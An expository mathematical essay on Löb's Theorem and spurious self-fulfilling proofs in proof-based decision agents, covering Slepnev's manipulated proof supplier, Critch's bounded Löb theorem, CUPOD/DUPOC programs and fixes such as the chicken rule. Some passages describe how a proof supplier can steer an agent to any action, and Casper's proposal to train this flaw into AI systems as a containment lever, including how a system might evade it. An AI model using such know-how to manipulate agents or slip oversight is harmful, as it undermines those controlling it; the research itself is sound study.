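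The design also has a practical motive. Fallenstein points out that realistic agents will seldom be able to prove that an action is the best one available. What Fallenstein calls a "meliorizer" instead keeps a fallback action and departs from it only if it proves, within a time limit, that another action pays more. With $10 as the fallback and $5 as the alternative, the meliorizer is the agent in the five-and-ten problem, and a designer could easily arrive at it without having any particular sentence in mind. If the fallback is $5, the meliorizer can prove from the world's code that $10 pays more, and it correctly switches. With two actions, the rule does harm only when the designer has already picked the better one as the fallback.

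## How whoever supplies or orders the proofs chooses the action

The agents described so far search for their own proofs, but an agent might instead receive them from another program, a person, or a component that a different team wrote. Checking each proof and acting only on valid ones does not always protect such an agent from a bad choice. Slepnev's *An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT* constructs a supplier that gives the agent a valid proof that leads it to take the worse action.

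### A proof that would have to contain itself

In Slepnev's example, action 1 pays 5 and any other action pays 10. The agent program A receives a proof P as input. If P is a valid proof that some action is best, A takes that action. Otherwise it decides by its own means, which could be excellent. "Action a is best" here means that for some payoff u,

(A = a → U = u) and (A ≠ a → U ≤ u).

Vladimir Nesov, who worked on UDT with Slepnev, uses the term "moral argument" in *Controlling Constant Programs* for a proved statement that an agent is built to act on. The term has nothing to do with ethics.

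The agent now has an input, and its output may depend on which proof it receives, so "A = a" is no longer a complete claim. The claim has to be about A(P), the output of A on input P. Slepnev's first version of the program uses a claim of this form, but it cannot work, because the last line of P would be a statement about A(P) with P written out in full. If P is a thousand characters long, its last line would contain those thousand characters and some more, so P would be longer than itself. Writing the code number of P as a numeral doesn't help, because the numeral is longer still.

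No proof at all can convince this first agent, not even an honest one, so it always falls back on its own means.

### The program that generates the proof

A short description can pick out a very long text. Slepnev therefore introduces a program Q that generates the proof, and lets the statement refer to the proof as "the output of Q", written Q(). The two programs become:

```
U:     if A(Q()) = 1: return 5
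       otherwise: return 10

A(P):  if P is a valid proof of
          "(A(Q()) = a → U = u) and (A(Q()) ≠ a → U ≤ u)"
          for some a and u: return a
       otherwise: decide by other means
```

The world program runs A on whatever Q returns, so A(Q()) is the action the agent really takes. Now let X be the sentence

(A(Q()) = 1 → U = 5) and (A(Q()) ≠ 1 → U ≤ 5),

which makes action 1 the best. Q goes through all PA proofs until it finds a proof of X, and returns that proof. Q mentions X and X mentions Q, which quining allows. The rest is a short derivation:

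1. Suppose, inside PA, that □X.
2. Q then finds a proof of X and returns it.
3. A checks this proof, finds it valid, and returns 1.
4. The world program therefore returns 5, so the first half of X is true.
5. The second half is true as well, because it begins with the false claim that A(Q()) ≠ 1.
6. So PA proves □X → X, and by Löb's Theorem it proves X.

Q therefore finds a valid proof that action 1 is best and gives it to the agent. The agent takes action 1 and gets 5, when it could have had 10.

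When run together, the three programs obey proofs of the form "the agent will take action 1". None of them contains a rule for this, so someone who inspected A alone could miss it. PA can prove that if A(Q()) = 1, then X is true, so a proof of A(Q()) = 1 would yield a proof of X, and Q and A would turn that into action 1.

The construction also answers an objection to Casper's claim that an adversary could show an agent a proof of its own action. The objection is that the theorem would have to be "the agent takes action a when shown this very proof", so the proof would have to contain itself, which not every proof format allows. Slepnev's first version fails for this reason. In the second, the proof refers to itself only as the output of Q, and the derivation works for any proof of X that Q returns. The format only has to allow proofs that mention a program, and PA does.

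The objection does reveal one condition, that A must accept statements about A(Q()) as statements about its own action. A has good reason to do so, since the world program runs A(Q()).

### What a manipulator needs

The manipulator has to know the agent's program, or enough of it for PA to prove that the agent acts on a valid proof of this form. This is because X is a sentence about that program, and step 3 depends on how the program treats its input. The agent may know less. A comment below *Controlling Constant Programs* points out that an outsider with more understanding could prove which action an agent will take even if the agent could not.

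The manipulator also has to control which valid proofs reach the agent. PA proves that actions other than 1 yield 10, so there is an easy, natural proof that action 2 is best. If Q returned the first proof it found that any action was best, step 2 would fail, because the existence of a proof of X would not guarantee that Q returns one. Nesov, commenting on Slepnev's post, says Q differs from a normal proof search only in ignoring such natural proofs instead of accepting any suitable one. He calls this "motivated skepticism" and thinks it bodes ill for "oracle" AI, a proposed system that only answers questions, because people who took its valid arguments seriously could be argued into anything.

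For this derivation, PA must be able to show that if there is a proof of X, the agent will act on it. Adding one more proof to those the agent collects from many sources would not be enough.

Every line of the manipulator's proof follows from PA's axioms, and its conclusion is true, so A can't protect itself by checking the proof. The manipulation even depends on this check, since step 3 relies on A accepting every valid proof and then acting on it.

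The chosen action can also be a bad one. The derivation still works if we replace 1 with any action a, and 5 with the payoff that a really brings, however low. Slepnev's agent lacks even the weak protection that the list of payoffs gave the agent in the five-and-ten problem.

This comes close to the stronger reading of Casper's claim, that such proofs could drive one agent to any of its actions. It is still true that no program provably obeys proofs about two different actions, but here the program is A and Q together. A manipulator who wants a different action writes a different Q, which changes the combined program but not the agent's rule for judging proofs.

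In Slepnev's version of the attack, Q tries all proofs in order, so its running time grows exponentially with the length of the proof it needs. He asked whether a program could build the self-referential proof directly, perhaps by following the steps of Löb's Theorem, and said he had tried this first and failed. A commenter replied with a three-line sketch but no worked-out program.

### A bad supplier by accident

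The supplier need not be an enemy. Wei Dai's UDT leaves working out logical consequences to an unspecified "mathematical intuition module". Slepnev concludes that such a module can be harmful even if it returns only valid arguments, and that a designer could build a harmful one without meaning to.

Suppose the world program has to carry out a long calculation before it returns 10:

```
U:     if A(Q()) = 1: return 5
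       otherwise: run a long calculation, then return 10
```

A genuine proof that action 2 yields 10 has to establish how the calculation ends. If it follows the run step by step, a calculation of a billion steps requires a proof of at least a billion lines. The spurious proof for action 1 can leave out the calculation, because the program never reaches it if the agent takes action 1. The spurious proof therefore stays about the same length however long the calculation is, and a search that tries short proofs first may find it before the genuine one.

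A slow calculation thus takes away the protection that trying short proofs first gave an even-handed agent in the plain five-and-ten problem.

How firm the conclusion is depends on what "first" means. In Slepnev's example, the designer wants only to save time, so the module looks first at the actions that are likely to have shorter proofs. It finishes looking for a proof that action 1 is best before it turns to action 2. If X has a proof, this module is certain to find some proof in favour of action 1, and the agent then takes action 1. PA can verify this, so Löb's Theorem applies and the agent gets 5.

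A module that goes through the proofs of all actions together, in order of length, is harder to analyze. Even if X has a proof, that proof may not be shorter than every rival, so step 2 is again in doubt. A commenter asked Slepnev whether someone could design a world that guarantees such an agent will find a particular spurious proof first. He said he didn't know.

Another commenter made several attempts. In one, the world program first looks for a proof that action 1 is best, with a payoff of 5. If it finds one, it gives a payoff of 5 for action 1 and 0 for anything else. An argument like the one for X shows that the proof exists, and the agent takes action 1. But the world program finds that proof whatever the agent is, so no agent could get more than 5. Action 1 is the best available, and nobody has misled the agent. The commenter withdrew the example for this reason, and the thread ends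 without a working one.

Slepnev adds that if the long calculation ended in 0 instead of 10, the agent might take action 1 because of the same spurious proof. Action 1 would then be the right choice, so someone who looked only at the agent's results would see nothing wrong.

### Predicting the action from the search order

Benson-Tilsen shows how much the order matters for an agent that evaluates all its actions the same way. He gives the agent a halting oracle, an imaginary device that correctly reports whether PA proves a given sentence. For each action a, the agent uses the oracle to find the first payoff u on a fixed list for which PA proves A = a → U = u. It then takes the action with the highest payoff found this way, breaking ties by a fixed rule. Benson-Tilsen assumes that PA can prove each action's actual payoff.

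The Löb argument was doubtful for even-handed agents because they might not learn of a proof even if one existed. With the oracle, the agent is sure to learn of any proof that exists, so only the order of the lists matters.

Most of that order is irrelevant too. For each action, the agent records either the true payoff or the payoff at the top of the list. Suppose it recorded some other payoff for the ten-dollar bill. PA would then prove that taking the bill pays 10 and also that it pays something else, so it would prove that the agent doesn't take it. But then PA would prove, for every amount, that taking the bill pays that amount. This includes the amount at the top of the list, so the agent would have recorded that one instead.

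With two actions, the agent takes the worse one exactly when the payoff at the top of the better action's list loses two comparisons. It must lose to the payoff at the top of the worse action's list and to what the worse action really pays. The tie-breaking rule settles any equal comparison. For the five-and-ten problem with possible payoffs of 0, 5 and 10, the rule gives these results:

| First payoff tried for the $5 bill | First payoff tried for the $10 bill | Ties go to | Bill taken |
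|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0 | either | $5 |
| 0 | 5 | either | $10 |
| 0 | 0 | $10 | $10 |
| 0 | 0 | $5 | $5 |
| 10 | 10 | either | $10 |

The agent in the fourth row treats both bills alike, trying the payoffs from the lowest up, and favours the $5 only if there is a tie. Suppose, inside PA, that there is a proof that the agent takes the $5. PA then proves that it doesn't take the $10, so PA also proves that taking the $10 pays 0, and the agent records 0 for that bill. For the $5 bill it records either 5, which wins, or 0, which wins the tie. Either way it takes the $5, so by Löb's Theorem PA proves that it does. The agent gets $5 instead of $10 because of a tie-breaking rule that might seem too trivial to document.

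With more than two actions, the agent takes the one that wins this contest against each of the others. Benson-Tilsen proves that there is always exactly one such action, and that a single pass through the actions finds it. MIRI highlighted this algorithm when it released the report in October 2014.

Whoever writes the lists can therefore make the agent take any action that pays more than the lowest payoff on the lists. They put the highest possible payoff at the top of that action's list and the lowest at the top of all the others. If PA proved that the agent takes the chosen action, the agent would record the lowest payoff for every other action and something higher for the chosen one, so it would take the chosen one. PA can prove this conditional, so by Löb's Theorem PA also proves that the agent takes the chosen action, and the agent takes it.

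An honest designer can use the same result to find a safe order. The last row of the table is safe because the top payoff on the ten-dollar bill's list is 10, which the $5 bill cannot beat. Benson-Tilsen proves that when the designer doesn't know the true payoffs, the only search strategy that guarantees the best action is to start every list with a payoff at least as high as any possible outcome. If one action's list started lower, another action's true payoff might exceed that first entry. The other action would then beat the one with the low entry, even if the latter had by far the highest true payoff.

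Starting with the highest payoff works much like the chicken rule. If PA proved that the agent does not take some action, the agent would record the highest payoff for that action, an impossibly good result, and would therefore favor it. Benson-Tilsen shows that this cannot happen if PA is sound, so the agent records only true payoffs.

Benson-Tilsen's uniqueness result concerns the order of the lists in this kind of agent, so it doesn't rule out other designs. No real program has a halting oracle, and in practice PA may be unable to prove how much utility an action yields. He claims only "small evidence" that agents that know all the logical consequences of their beliefs must limit what they know about themselves.

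### Could training produce the weakness?

A programmer wrote the rule for each of these agents. Casper's idea is instead to teach the flaw to an advanced AI system, based on the view that respect for proofs about oneself is a high-level stance in decision theory. The paper doesn't describe how to teach it. For a different flaw, an aversion to assigning probabilities without data, it proposes using texts from one school of statistics and practice problems on which the schools disagree. Teaching a system to obey proofs would presumably look similar.

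Other parts of the paper support Casper's doubt that the flaw would last. A system that learns of a weakness may find a way round it, and Casper remarks that reading the paper could help it do so. The system may also build a successor whose training need not include the unusual lessons that produced the flaw, and even a flawed decision theory can recommend its own replacement. These doubts weaken Casper's suggestion that people could use the flaw to contain a misbehaving system. Anyone else who knew the system well enough and controlled the proofs it received could also exploit the flaw, which weakens the suggestion further.

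Slepnev's construction and Benson-Tilsen's theorem are mathematical results about idealized programs, while Casper's paper is an argument about future systems. It reports no experiment in which anyone trained the flaw into a system or exploited it.

A trained habit of obeying proofs also falls short of the condition that Löb's Theorem requires. A system might go along with every proof its testers showed it, but that would not make it provable in PA that it always will. Casper does not explain how teaching would supply the formal understanding that the argument assumes.

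## What changes when the proof search is limited

Most of the derivations so far concern agents that act on whether PA has a proof at all, however long. A real program has to stop searching at some point and act. With a limit of k symbols on the proofs it considers, the simplest proof-obeying agent becomes this program, Aₖ:

```
if PA proves "Aₖ = a" in at most k symbols: return a
otherwise: return b
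```

It always halts, because there are only finitely many texts of k symbols or fewer.

### Does Löb's Theorem still apply?

Löb's Theorem applies as before only if PA proves "if Aₖ = a has a proof, then Aₖ = a". PA can no longer derive this from the source code, because a proof with more than k symbols has no effect on the program. The weakness might therefore seem limited to imaginary agents with unlimited time.

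Limiting the program's search doesn't change PA, which still proves the same theorems, including those about this program. But the program can now find a proof of Aₖ = a only if PA has one of at most k symbols. A proof that followed the program's run step by step would be far too long, since the run may check every string of up to k symbols. The self-fulfilling proof reasons from the program's source code instead, so it can be much shorter than the run it describes.

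Write □⟨n⟩P for the sentence saying that PA has a proof of P with at most n symbols. PA can still prove

□⟨k⟩(Aₖ = a) → Aₖ = a

from the source code. But for a single value of k this tells us nothing, because PA proves □⟨k⟩P → P for every sentence P and every particular k. If P has a proof within k symbols, P is a theorem and the implication follows. If it has none, PA can establish this by checking the finitely many candidates. PA even proves that it has no proof of a contradiction within a million symbols. So we can't simply put □⟨k⟩ in place of □ in Löb's Theorem.

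One short argument from Aₖ's source code proves the implication for every k, whereas for an arbitrary sentence PA may need a separate, enormous check for each k.

### Critch's bounded theorem

Critch (2016) proved a version of Löb's Theorem for this situation, the Parametric Bounded Löb Theorem. Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022), in *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*, use the following form of it. Suppose PA proves

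for all k > k₁, □⟨f(k)⟩p[k] → p[k].

Then there is a number k₂ such that PA proves

for all k > k₂, p[k].

The symbols have these meanings:

- k is a variable that stands for a natural number, here the program's budget.
- p[k] is a statement about k, such as "Aₖ = a".
- f(k) is the number of symbols allowed for a proof of p[k]. The function f must be increasing and computable, and it must grow faster than lg k, the base-2 logarithm of k.
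- k₁ is the point above which the premise holds, and k₂ is the point above which the conclusion holds.

For the agent Aₖ, let p[k] be "Aₖ = a", f(k) be k, and k₁ be 0. The premise follows from the agent's source code, so PA proves Aₖ = a for all large k, and the agent does a. For these k, the "otherwise" line has no effect, just as in the agent with unlimited time.

The condition involves a logarithm because writing k takes about lg k symbols. A proof of p[k] has to contain p[k], and therefore k. If f(k) were too small to fit k, no proof of p[k] could fit either, and the premise would hold even for a false statement such as "k ≠ k". Critch and colleagues define the condition as f(k) eventually exceeding some positive multiple of lg k, which can't be quite enough, since that multiple might be too small for k to fit. The proof requires f(k) to eventually exceed every multiple of lg k, as f(k)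 = k does.

### Where the proof changes

The original proof uses D1, D2 and D3 without tracking proof lengths, but the bounded version has to track them. Critch and colleagues make four assumptions about the proof system. It can express any computable function, write the number k in about lg k characters, and use abbreviations within proofs. It can also prove that a given proof of n characters is valid, and this second proof is at most a constant multiple of n characters long. Critch's general theorem allows the second proof's length, e(n), to grow faster than linearly in n, but requires a stronger condition on f.

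With lengths attached, the sentence L from Löb's proof becomes a statement L[k] for each k:

L[k] ↔ (□⟨g(k)⟩L[k] → p[k]).

Here g(k) is a new length limit that we still have to choose. PA then reasons as follows about any large k:

1. Suppose L[k] has a proof within g(k) symbols.
2. Then the statement that it has such a proof can itself be proved in about e(g(k)) symbols. This is D3 with a price.
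3. Combining these proofs as in the original argument gives a proof of p[k]. Its length is about g(k) + e(g(k)), plus some multiple of lg k for writing out the statements.
4. If this total is at most f(k), the premise of the theorem gives p[k].
5. So □⟨g(k)⟩L[k] → p[k] holds without the supposition, which means that L[k] holds.

Steps 1 to 5 are one proof that covers all large k. To prove L[k] for a particular k, we only have to insert that number, so the proof's length is a fixed amount plus a multiple of lg k. If this is less than g(k), PA can prove □⟨g(k)⟩L[k], and p[k] follows.

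The limit g(k) must therefore be large enough for the proof of L[k] and small enough for the proof in step 3 to fit within f(k). If checking a proof takes only a constant multiple of its length, some g meets both requirements whenever f outgrows every multiple of lg k. PA must also prove that the lengths fit, since the argument inside PA uses this fact. This is presumably what Levine means by the "internal domination" that Critch's theorem requires.

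### A program that defects against its copy

Critch and colleagues apply the theorem to a Prisoner's Dilemma between two programs that can read each other's source code. Each program either cooperates or defects. In one version, each gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 3 and the other gets 0. Each program gets more by defecting, whatever the other does, yet both get more from mutual cooperation than from mutual defection.

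One of these programs is CUPOD(k), short for "Cooperate Unless Proof of Defection":

```
if PA proves "my opponent defects against me" in at most k symbols: defect
otherwise: cooperate
```

This agent defects only if it finds a valid proof in PA that its opponent defects. If PA is sound, it therefore never defects against an opponent that cooperates with it.

One would expect two copies of CUPOD(k) to cooperate. Either copy would defect only if it proved that the other defects, which seems to require proving that the other has proved that the first defects, and so on without end. No proof of k symbols could contain that endless chain, so both searches should fail.

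Both copies defect when k is large. Let p[k] be the statement "CUPOD(k) defects against CUPOD(k)". If p[k] has a proof within k symbols, each copy finds it and defects, so p[k] is true. PA proves this implication from the source code, and the bounded theorem then implies that p[k] holds for all large enough k. There is no regress, because the proof uses one self-referential statement instead of a series of proofs about proofs.

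CUPOD is thus a proof-obeying program with a finite budget, at least against a copy of itself. Its code searches only for proofs about the opponent's action, and these concern its own action only when the opponent is a copy. An inspector who looked for a line about the program's own action would therefore miss the weakness, much as one would miss it in Slepnev's agent by reading only that agent's code.

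A smaller limit on proof length would restore cooperation between the copies. Ten characters are too few to state that the opponent defects, so two copies of CUPOD(10) cooperate. But CUPOD(10) also cooperates with DefectBot, because it can't prove in ten characters that DefectBot always defects. With a limit of a billion characters, CUPOD finds that proof and defects.

### The same mechanism in cooperation

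The two players on the Kripke chain, who each cooperate exactly when PA proves that the other does, are copies of a program that Barasz and colleagues call FairBot. There is also a direct proof that two FairBots cooperate, which Slepnev was the first to find. Suppose two FairBots have different source code. Let A be the statement that the first cooperates with the second, and B the statement that the second cooperates with the first.

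1. From the two programs, PA proves □A → B and □B → A.
2. A proof of "A and B" yields a proof of each part, so PA proves □(A ∧ B) → A ∧ B.
3. By Löb's Theorem, PA proves A ∧ B.

The argument works for FairBots written in different programming languages because it doesn't depend on the two programs acting alike, whereas CliqueBot cooperates only with an exact copy. The FairBots can even search for proofs in different systems, such as PA+1 for one and PA with the false axiom that PA is inconsistent for the other. These systems contradict each other, but both prove everything that PA proves, and PA's proofs are enough for the argument.

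DUPOC(k), "Defect Unless Proof of Cooperation", is a FairBot with a budget. Its code is CUPOD's with the two actions exchanged, and so is its result:

| Program | Searches for a proof that the opponent | If it finds one | Otherwise | Two copies, for large k |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CUPOD(k) | defects | defects | cooperates | both defect |
| DUPOC(k) | cooperates | cooperates | defects | both cooperate |

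Critch and colleagues presented the DUPOC case to about 100 computer science graduate students and faculty. After about five minutes of discussion in small groups, around 95% guessed that the searches would fail and both copies would defect.

In both rows the self-fulfilling proof determines the action, and nothing in the mechanism favours the better outcome. The outcome depends on which statement the designer makes the program act on. The default action doesn't matter against a copy. DUPOC defects by default but gets 2 against its copy, while CUPOD cooperates by default and gets 1. If PA is sound, DUPOC also never cooperates with an opponent that defects against it.

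The effect persists when the programs randomize their actions. Critch and colleagues describe a DUPOC that looks for a proof that its opponent cooperates with probability at least q. If it finds one, it cooperates with probability q. For large k, two copies both cooperate with probability at least 2q − 1, which is 0.8 when q is 0.9.

Critch and colleagues also apply the result to institutions that open their workings to each other. If two companies cooperate only because neither understands the other well enough to predict defection, they might start to defect once they understand each other better. Critch and colleagues therefore suggest that institutions adopt DUPOC-like policies before they become transparent. This is an analogy, since the theorem assumes an exact rule for responding to proofs, and few companies have one.

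### Machine-checked results

The bounded arguments involve a lot of bookkeeping, which makes mistakes easy. In *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026) used Lean 4 to check them. They built on the logic library behind Saitou and Noguchi's proofs and replaced the unspecified proof system of Critch and colleagues with a concrete one. Their system is PA with names for the two actions and an axiom that one of the names stands for 0 and the other for 1. Proof length is measured in symbols. AI systems wrote most of the roughly 159,000 lines of code, but Lean checks every proof, whoever wrote it. A reader still has to judge whether the ten basic definitions mean what they should.

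Duclaux and colleagues proved that the work needed to check a proof is at most a polynomial of degree 16 in the proof's length. This took about 96,000 of the lines. Their bound replaces the stronger assumption that the work is at most a constant multiple of the length. The weaker bound is enough when f(k) = k, because the proofs that PA has to check inside the argument are only about as long as some power of lg k, and k eventually outgrows any such power. So two copies of DUPOC(k) cooperate for all large k, without any assumption about how much work checking takes.

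They also settled what happens when DUPOC(k) meets CUPOD(k). Critch and colleagues had conjectured that DUPOC defects and CUPOD cooperates, but they couldn't prove it. The two programs are mirror images, though an ordinary proof system need not treat the two actions symmetrically. The new system does, because exchanging the names of the actions throughout a proof gives another valid proof of the same length. The result then takes a few steps:

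1. Exchanging the actions in both programs turns DUPOC into CUPOD and CUPOD into DUPOC, and reverses what each of them does.
2. This gives the same match with the players in the other order, so the two programs must take opposite actions.
3. DUPOC can't cooperate while CUPOD defects, because DUPOC never cooperates with a defector.
4. So DUPOC defects and CUPOD cooperates.

CUPOD cooperates and DUPOC defects for every k, not just large ones. Each program takes its default action because its proof search fails. The statements they search for are true, but neither has a proof within k symbols. This result is for this particular proof system, and another system might lack the exact symmetry.

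A third result corrects an error about DIMCID(k), which Critch and colleagues define as a program that defects if it proves "if I cooperate, my opponent defects". They wrote that it cooperates with CooperateBot, the program that always cooperates, but Duclaux and colleagues proved that for large k it defects against every opponent. The "if" is material implication, so a proof that DIMCID defects can be extended by a few symbols into a proof of the whole implication, which makes DIMCID defect. The bounded theorem, applied with f(k) = k/2 to leave room for the extra symbols, then shows that DIMCID defects. This is the spurious proof of the five-and-ten problem in a program that halts. Against CooperateBot, defecting happens to score higher. Against DUPOC, both players defect and get 1 each, whereas a program that provably cooperated would have got 2.

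According to Duclaux and colleagues, A. M. Berns's *ModalAgents* (2026) had already used Lean to formalize the players that Barasz and colleagues studied, but without any limit on the length of proofs.

### The cost of proving that a search failed

Duclaux and colleagues also examined all 78 pairings among twelve programs and determined the outcomes of 69. The other nine depend on whether one program can prove, within its budget, that another program's search fails.

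With no limit on proof length, PA never proves that a sentence is unprovable. It can prove that a sentence has no proof within k symbols, but that proof may itself be longer than k symbols. For example, suppose a program cooperates if it finds a proof within k symbols that it defects, and otherwise defects. If PA is sound, no such proof exists, so the search fails and the program defects. The statement that it defects is then true but has no proof within k symbols.

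The general question is how long a PA proof must be to show that PA has no proof of a contradiction within n symbols. Harvey Friedman and Pavel Pudlák showed that the length must be at least some fixed positive power of n. As far as Duclaux and colleagues know, it remains open whether about n symbols are enough. So the bounded theorem gives short proofs of statements that are true because a search finds a proof of them, but it doesn't help with statements that are true because a search finds no proof. Predicting an agent that acts because its search found no proof may require solving this open problem first.

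### How large the budget must be

None of these results gives a number for k₂. The budget must at least exceed the length of the statement to be proved, so ten symbols are too few. Beyond that, the theorem guarantees only that some threshold exists, and Duclaux and colleagues did not calculate it.

Their bound on checking would give a very high threshold, since, ignoring constants, k overtakes the sixteenth power of lg k for good only at about 3.5 × 10³². An argument based on this bound would guarantee nothing for smaller budgets. Checking may require much less than the bound allows, in which case the threshold may also be much lower. If checking requires a constant multiple, as Critch and colleagues assume, the threshold depends on that constant and on the length of the basic proof, which nobody has worked out for a specific pair of programs.

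Levine lists as an open problem how many symbols the shortest proof of Löb's conclusion might need, given a proof of the premise with k symbols. An explicit polynomial in k would let us calculate how long a proof the search must allow. As a first step, Levine proposes writing two programs in a weak proof system and recording the smallest k at which they cooperate.

Searching through all texts would be infeasible even with a modest length limit. The code of Critch and colleagues uses 100 different characters, so there are 100ᵏ texts of length k, or 10²⁰⁰⁰ when k is 1,000. But the theorem doesn't depend on the order of the search, only on whether the program finds a proof within the limit if there is one. If both copies of DUPOC try the self-fulfilling proof first, they find it and cooperate almost at once. Critch and colleagues conjecture that with a well-guided search two copies could do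 this on an ordinary home computer. Two copies of CUPOD would defect just as quickly if their search were guided towards their own self-fulfilling proof.

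## How to block the self-fulfilling proof

Limiting the proof search does not remove the weakness, so a designer has to block the argument at another step. In the five-and-ten problem, let S be the sentence "if the agent takes the five-dollar bill, its payoff is 5, and if it takes the ten-dollar bill, its payoff is 0." PA proves □S → S, so by Löb's Theorem it also proves S, and the agent takes the $5. A designer can change what the agent does with a proof of S, prevent PA from proving □S → S, leave the agent uncertain whether it will take the $10, or drop one of the conditions that Löb's Theorem requires.

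### The chicken rule

In April 2011 Vladimir Nesov arrived at the chicken rule, by which an agent takes any action it proves it will not take. In a comment below *A model of UDT with a halting oracle* he gives his original wording: "To avoid confusion, immediately perform any action that implies absurdity". Added to the agent in the five-and-ten problem, it takes two lines:

```
if PA proves "not A = 5": return 5
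if PA proves "not A = 10": return 10
if PA proves "(A = 5 → U = x) and (A = 10 → U = y)"
   for some x and y with x > y: return 5
otherwise: return 10
```

Suppose PA proved A = 10 → U = 0. PA also proves A = 10 → U = 10 from the world's code. The world program returns only one payoff, so PA would prove that the agent does not take $10. One of the first two lines would then apply, and the agent would take an action that PA had proved it would not take. If PA is sound, this can't happen, so PA proves neither A = 10 → U = 0 nor S. The rule blocks the inference from "PA proves S" to "the agent takes $5".

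The Kripke chain confirms the result:

| Formula | World 0 | World 1 | World 2 | All later worlds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PA proves "not A = 5" | true | false | false | false |
| PA proves "not A = 10" | true | true | false | false |
| PA proves that $5 pays more | true | true | false | false |
| Action | $5 | $10 | $10 | $10 |

At world 0 every provability sentence is true, so the first line applies. At world 1 the second line applies. From world 2 on, no proof meets any of the conditions, so the agent takes $10 by default. If the designer swaps the first two lines, the agent takes $10 at world 0, $5 at world 1, and still $10 from world 2 on.

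The argument requires PA to be sound, not just consistent. Slepnev first wrote that a proof of a wrong payoff would make the formal system inconsistent, but changed this to "unsound" after a reader pointed out the mistake. The system T from earlier, PA with the false axiom that PA is inconsistent, shows the difference. If the agent searches for proofs in T, then T, which proves its own inconsistency, proves that the first line applies and that the agent takes $5. So T also proves "not A = 10". But T is consistent, so it has no proof of "not A = 5". The first line therefore doesn't apply, the second does, and the agent takes $10 even though T proves it doesn't. If the search is limited, the program always halts, so consistency is enough.

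If PA is sound, there is never a proof for the agent to defy, so the first two lines never apply. Yet deleting them would make the agent take $5, because PA's theorems are about the program as written, including those lines. With the lines in the program, PA can't prove that a proof of S would lead to $5.

The chicken rule also works on the simplest proof-obeying agent, which does a if PA proves A = a and otherwise does b. A proof of A = a easily extends to a proof that the agent does not do b. If the program checks the chicken rule first, the agent would do b on finding such a proof, which would make the proof's conclusion false. So no such proof exists, and the instruction to do a when PA proves A = a never applies.

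An agent with a limited search needs a larger limit when it looks for proofs of "not A = a" than when it looks for payoffs. Suppose it found a proof of A = 10 → U = 0 that barely fit within its limit. The proof of "not A = 10" would be slightly longer, since it also includes the proof of A = 10 → U = 10, and the agent might miss it if both searches had the same limit. Slepnev dislikes such limits because each is a "magic constant" that nobody can derive from the world program. His agent uses a halting oracle instead. If PA proves that some action is best, his agent takes it.

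That guarantee requires PA to prove a payoff for every action. If it can't, the program is supposed to "break down and cry". A reader proposed assigning a payoff of 0 to any action without a provable one. Slepnev agreed that the program would then run, but he did not want to call its choice optimal. Worlds where some action has no provable payoff often come from games between players with different payoffs or programs, and he had no good solution for those games.

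The main drawback is that the agent, which reasons in PA, can't predict its own action. PA can't prove that the agent leaves the $5, so it can't prove that the agent takes the $10 either. In the table, A = 10 is false at world 0 and true everywhere else, just like ¬□⊥. So PA proves that A = 10 is equivalent to the consistency of PA. An onlooker who reasons in PA+1 can therefore predict the agent's action.

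Benson-Tilsen finds this unsatisfactory because the agent seems to be deliberately sabotaging its knowledge of itself. He adds that it is unclear whether an agent able to rewrite its own code would keep the rule. The rule is also hard to extend to agents that reason with probabilities. The obvious version is to take any action with probability 0, but in one framework for assigning probabilities to mathematical sentences, this might only raise the action's probability to an infinitesimal. The rule also causes trouble in a world that punishes actions taken because of it.

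### Searching for the best payoff first

Fallenstein's satisficer, which acts only on a proof that its action reaches a fixed goal, avoids spurious proofs but depends on a well-chosen goal. A designer who doesn't know which goal to set can have the agent try all of them, starting with the most ambitious. This design goes by the names modal UDT and proof-based decision theory. For the two bills it is:

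```
for u = 10, 5, 0:
   for a = 5, 10:
      if PA proves "A = a → U = u": return a
otherwise: return 5
```

As with the chicken rule, a proof of S no longer leads the agent to take the $5. The agent looks for a proof that either bill pays 10 before it considers a payoff of 5, and A = 10 → U = 10 is easy to prove. The spurious claim that the ten-dollar bill pays 0 could matter only in the last round, which the agent never reaches.

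The agent can't be misled by a spurious implication that an action has a high payoff either, because, like the satisficer, it acts only on implications about the action it then takes.

On the chain, the agent first asks whether A = 5 → U = 10 is provable. At world 0 the answer is "yes", so the agent takes $5. This makes the statement false at world 0 and therefore unprovable at every higher world. There, the agent goes on to ask about A = 10 → U = 10, which is true at every world, so it takes $10 from world 1 on.

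If the program checks the ten-dollar bill first, it takes $10 at every world, and PA proves that it does. *From halting oracles to modal logic* reaches the same conclusion for a similar case in which the action that pays 10 comes first on the list. So a proof of this agent's own action is sometimes harmless. Once PA proves A = 10, it also proves A = 5 → U = 10, but the program has already found the proof it needs and never checks that sentence.

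*From halting oracles to modal logic* also describes how to turn any program of this type into equations for the chain. The method lists every possible pattern of "yes" and "no" answers to the program's provability queries, and runs the code on each pattern to see which action results. The formula for an action then states that one of the patterns leading to it is the actual one. Every reference to the agent and the world ends up inside a box, because an agent can't run the world that contains it and can only prove things about that world. The method works for any design with a fixed, finite list of such queries, including designs with the weakness.

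A reader of *Thoughts on the 5-10 Problem* proposes a one-formula variant. For each action a, the agent finds the highest u for which PA proves A = a → U ≥ u, then takes the action with the highest such u. This also rates each action by the best payoff PA can guarantee for it, so a spurious proof of a low payoff doesn't lower an action's rating when there is also a proof of a higher one.

### When the best-payoff search is optimal

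For a broad class of worlds, one can prove that no agent earns more than a best-payoff search with a suitable proof system. The result assumes that:

- there are finitely many actions and payoffs, and equations of the kind used on the chain describe both the agent and the world,
- PA proves that any two agents that take the same action receive the same payoff,
- the agent searches for proofs in a sound extension of PA that proves what each constant program would earn, where a constant program always returns the same action.

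Let f(a) be the payoff of the program that always returns a. The argument has four steps:

1. Suppose, inside the agent's proof system, that A = a. The agent then does the same as the constant program for a, so by the second condition it earns f(a).
2. The system therefore proves A = a → U = f(a) for every action a.
3. So the search stops, at the latest, when it reaches the highest of these payoffs.
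4. If it stopped earlier, the agent would take an action with a proof that it pays more than the highest f(a). Since the system is sound, the agent would really earn that much, which no agent can.

Consistency statements are enough to meet the third condition, so it does not require a special axiom for each world. The payoffs of constant programs are formulas without propositional letters, and one of the statements ¬□⊥, ¬□□⊥ and so on, with enough boxes, always settles them.

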